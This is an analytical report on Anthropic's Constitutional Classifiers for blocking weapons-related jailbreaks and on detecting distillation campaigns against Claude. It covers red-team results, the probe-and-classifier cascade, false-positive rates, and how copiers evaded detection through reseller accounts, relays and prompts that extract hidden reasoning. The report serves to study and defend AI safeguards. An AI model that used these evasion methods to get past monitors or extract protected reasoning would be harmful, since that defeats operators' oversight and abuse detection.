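An operator can measure a detection rate if it runs the attacks itself. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard its Claude models against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude generate prompts and answers of each kind, translated some and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained an input filter and an output filter on the results.

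*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of the 2025 version of the filters on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

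Human attackers did better than the machine-generated prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions. By then, the 339 participants who got at least one answer had together spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

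Some conditions favoured the attackers. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to build a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

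For the next version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which catches disguises that are recognisable only when the prompt and answer are read together. It reads the prompt first, then checks each new part of the answer against the prompt. An attacker can still look for a better disguise, but disguises also make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

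Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the team tried a two-stage design. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a second one three times its size. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 and the second adds an average of 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total because it screens all the traffic.

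The January 2026 production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers Claude has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so total compute falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. That is a more than 40-fold reduction compared with a single exchange classifier that reads everything. Part of the reduction comes from ordinary engineering, since an updated second classifier alone cut compute threefold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

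For each exchange that reaches the second stage, the system combines the two detectors:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are logits, the totals that a detector computes before converting them to values between 0 and 1, so they can be negative. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, and the system refuses an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8, and the system passes a harmless exchange that the probe alone would have refused.

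Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than a second classifier's did, and the probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combination on the same exchanges, which inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block requests on its own.

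The probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained to call every token in it harmful would learn to flag ordinary openings. The training therefore gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not get the whole exchange flagged.

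The first tier of OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor checks whether content concerns biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. A question about a pathogen should therefore reach OpenAI's second tier even if it seems innocent, as should many legitimate questions from biologists.

### What the 0.05% counts

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a filter normally scores real traffic without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500.

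Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the measurement covers all traffic, and some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, and the share of flags that were correct is unknown.

Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop from the 2025 version's 0.38%. The two figures are hard to compare because the 0.38% is an uncertain increase in refused conversations, while the new figure is a share of individual queries. When the team measured its own version of the older design on production traffic, the rate was only 0.073%.

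| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the older design, but the production version refuses slightly more queries than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is its lower cost.

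The team set the first two systems in the table to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems flagged only 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. WildChat therefore overestimated the production flag rate, probably partly because it contains real jailbreaks. By contrast, thresholds set on tidy instructions produced far more false alarms on real prompts than researchers intended.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

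Hired attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They tried to get harmful answers to eight questions about weapons, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Nobody found one strategy that got harmful answers to all eight. One attack, found after 30 hours, worked on six or seven of them, and Cunningham and colleagues class it as a high-risk vulnerability.

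The result therefore does not mean that every harmful request failed, and it depends on a strict definition. Elsewhere in the paper, the team defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The attack that worked on six or seven seems to meet that looser definition.

Finding one vulnerability is also too little evidence to show that the production version is more robust than its predecessors. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. At the two-classifier system's rate, that chance would be about one in two.

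In earlier tests, the outcome depended heavily on who was attacking. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on an over-cautious prototype of the 2025 filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but a participant in the public demonstration then found one against the less restrictive version. Attackers in the bounty programme also failed to find one against the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

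These tests cover content that is forbidden no matter who asks for it. The harmful material has to appear somewhere in the exchange, even if disguised, so a filter that scans the text has something to detect.

### Cases where the wording was ordinary

In biology, medical research and weapons development often use the same terms. Anthropic reports five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve either purpose, but it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

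In one case, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. The wording triggered the block, and Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

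Two other researchers worked on toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons. The filter, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices from making known weapons, let most of their work through. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for the questions they asked. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity from institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

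Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in this kind of technical work, and that only users the company has vetted should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. Its evidence is a set of hand-picked cases, but the conclusion is consistent with the mathematical limit on distinguishing two people who send the same query.

The same problem arose outside science. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed that it was passing the personas off as human to make money. Most of the Claude accounts came through networks that resell access, and Anthropic often shuts down such accounts through its general checks for abuse.

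In another case, a buyer for Russian government and defence customers sent mundane requests for price quotations, tender documents and supplier searches, but the buyer's briefings to a director openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor could find this stated purpose by reading the account's work together, but not by reading only the request for a quotation.

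### Copying campaigns that repeated themselves

The clearest evidence from deployed models on ordinary-looking queries concerns distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies used resellers because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

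Many of the prompts would not have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a careful, well-reasoned data analysis. Its wording helped detection only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic also found signals outside the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, as if a program were spreading the load among them. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace these accounts to particular researchers, and to match Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It confirmed the MiniMax campaign by comparing the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

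Detecting a campaign does not identify who is running it. Repetitive queries can reveal that someone is collecting answers, but an honest company testing a product may send queries that are just as repetitive. Network addresses and staff profiles helped identify who was behind the accounts.

Some prompts made the unusual request that Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer, because such reasoning is especially useful for training another model. A filter can look for this request in a single query, just as it can look for a command to print every retrieved document, and Anthropic built a detector for it. The questions themselves could still be entirely ordinary.

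The later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Every request in Alibaba's reasoning-extraction system carried the same added instruction to write out Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

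Another company searched more systematically for requests that would get through, trying more than 12,000, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. The rejection rate in the initial trial would therefore have been a poor guide to how well the defences blocked the later campaign.

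### Relays with about six requests per account per day

Moonshot also used a much less noticeable method. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

The average volume per account differed enormously between campaigns:

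| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' sessions | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

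The last column assumes that all the accounts were active throughout and handled all the listed exchanges, so its figures are rough. Even so, a limit on queries per account that stopped Alibaba would not affect Moonshot's relay. The typical WildChat user in Khilar's tests sent about 33 queries a week, or nearly five a day, so the relay's accounts each sent barely more than an ordinary user.

The wording of the requests is unlikely to have exposed the relay either, because real customers had written them for their own purposes. The requests included an engineer's code for a state-owned company and an analysis of surveillance footage. Anthropic describes looking for irregular activity in request metadata, linking the accounts to a reseller network, and then identifying the organisation behind them. Khilar's proof about identical traffic does not cover this kind of evidence, which explains how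 an operator can find a relay even when its queries match those of honest users.

Some later steps were easier to recognise. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved exchanges and then sent Claude further requests designed to recover its hidden reasoning from them, so an operator that missed the relay might still catch the extraction. DeepSeek also selected customers who used certain programming tools and forwarded their requests, which could make a relay's mix of topics differ from that of ordinary traffic.

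The ten-day relay episode accounts for just over 1% of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July. Relays that kept their accounts unconnected would be the least likely to be counted, so the published cases probably overstate how easily operators find relays.

A company can copy a model without sending it any queries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. Ordinary users had written the prompts, and SenseTime had no account for Anthropic to examine. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations directly.

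### The US advisory and the companies' position

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Other organisations have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In 2026, Google published its own report on distillation attempts.

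In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also issued an advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies probably drew on evidence from the same American companies, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

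A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, rejected the accusation as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. TechRadar reports that the embassy had also denied earlier accusations, telling reporters that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment after Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Part of the dispute is about where legitimate use ends. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that companies and open-source groups commonly distil other systems in legitimate work, and the agencies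 accept that the technique itself is useful.

The advisory also suggests that evidence from outside the text may become harder to get. The agencies describe companies that spread their requests over several providers, so that no provider sees the whole campaign, and switch routes automatically when one blocks them. Some requests pass through third-party services that remove data about the user. An operator that identified DeepSeek's researchers from such data would have much less evidence without it. The agencies therefore want AI companies to share what they find.

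Another recommendation is for operators to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. In Khilar's tests, a customer who was only benchmarking a model set off the monitor about as often as a copying campaign did. If that customer received altered answers, they might publish scores that didn't reflect the model other customers were using. Actual distillers might notice the changes sooner, because the agencies say that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

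### Restricting what a copier can collect

Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy, which does not require recognising every copier. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Changing the text that comes before the hidden reasoning in a conversation is a common way to make the model reveal it, so a newer safeguard prevents new accounts from doing this. Anthropic can also require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

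Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of harvested data has fallen by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same range, but it specifies that the reduction is in reasoning rather than answers in general.

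The estimate can include only extraction that Anthropic recognised, both before and after the change. It also does not show how much the safeguards affect a relay, which can still forward a customer's question and keep the finished answer.
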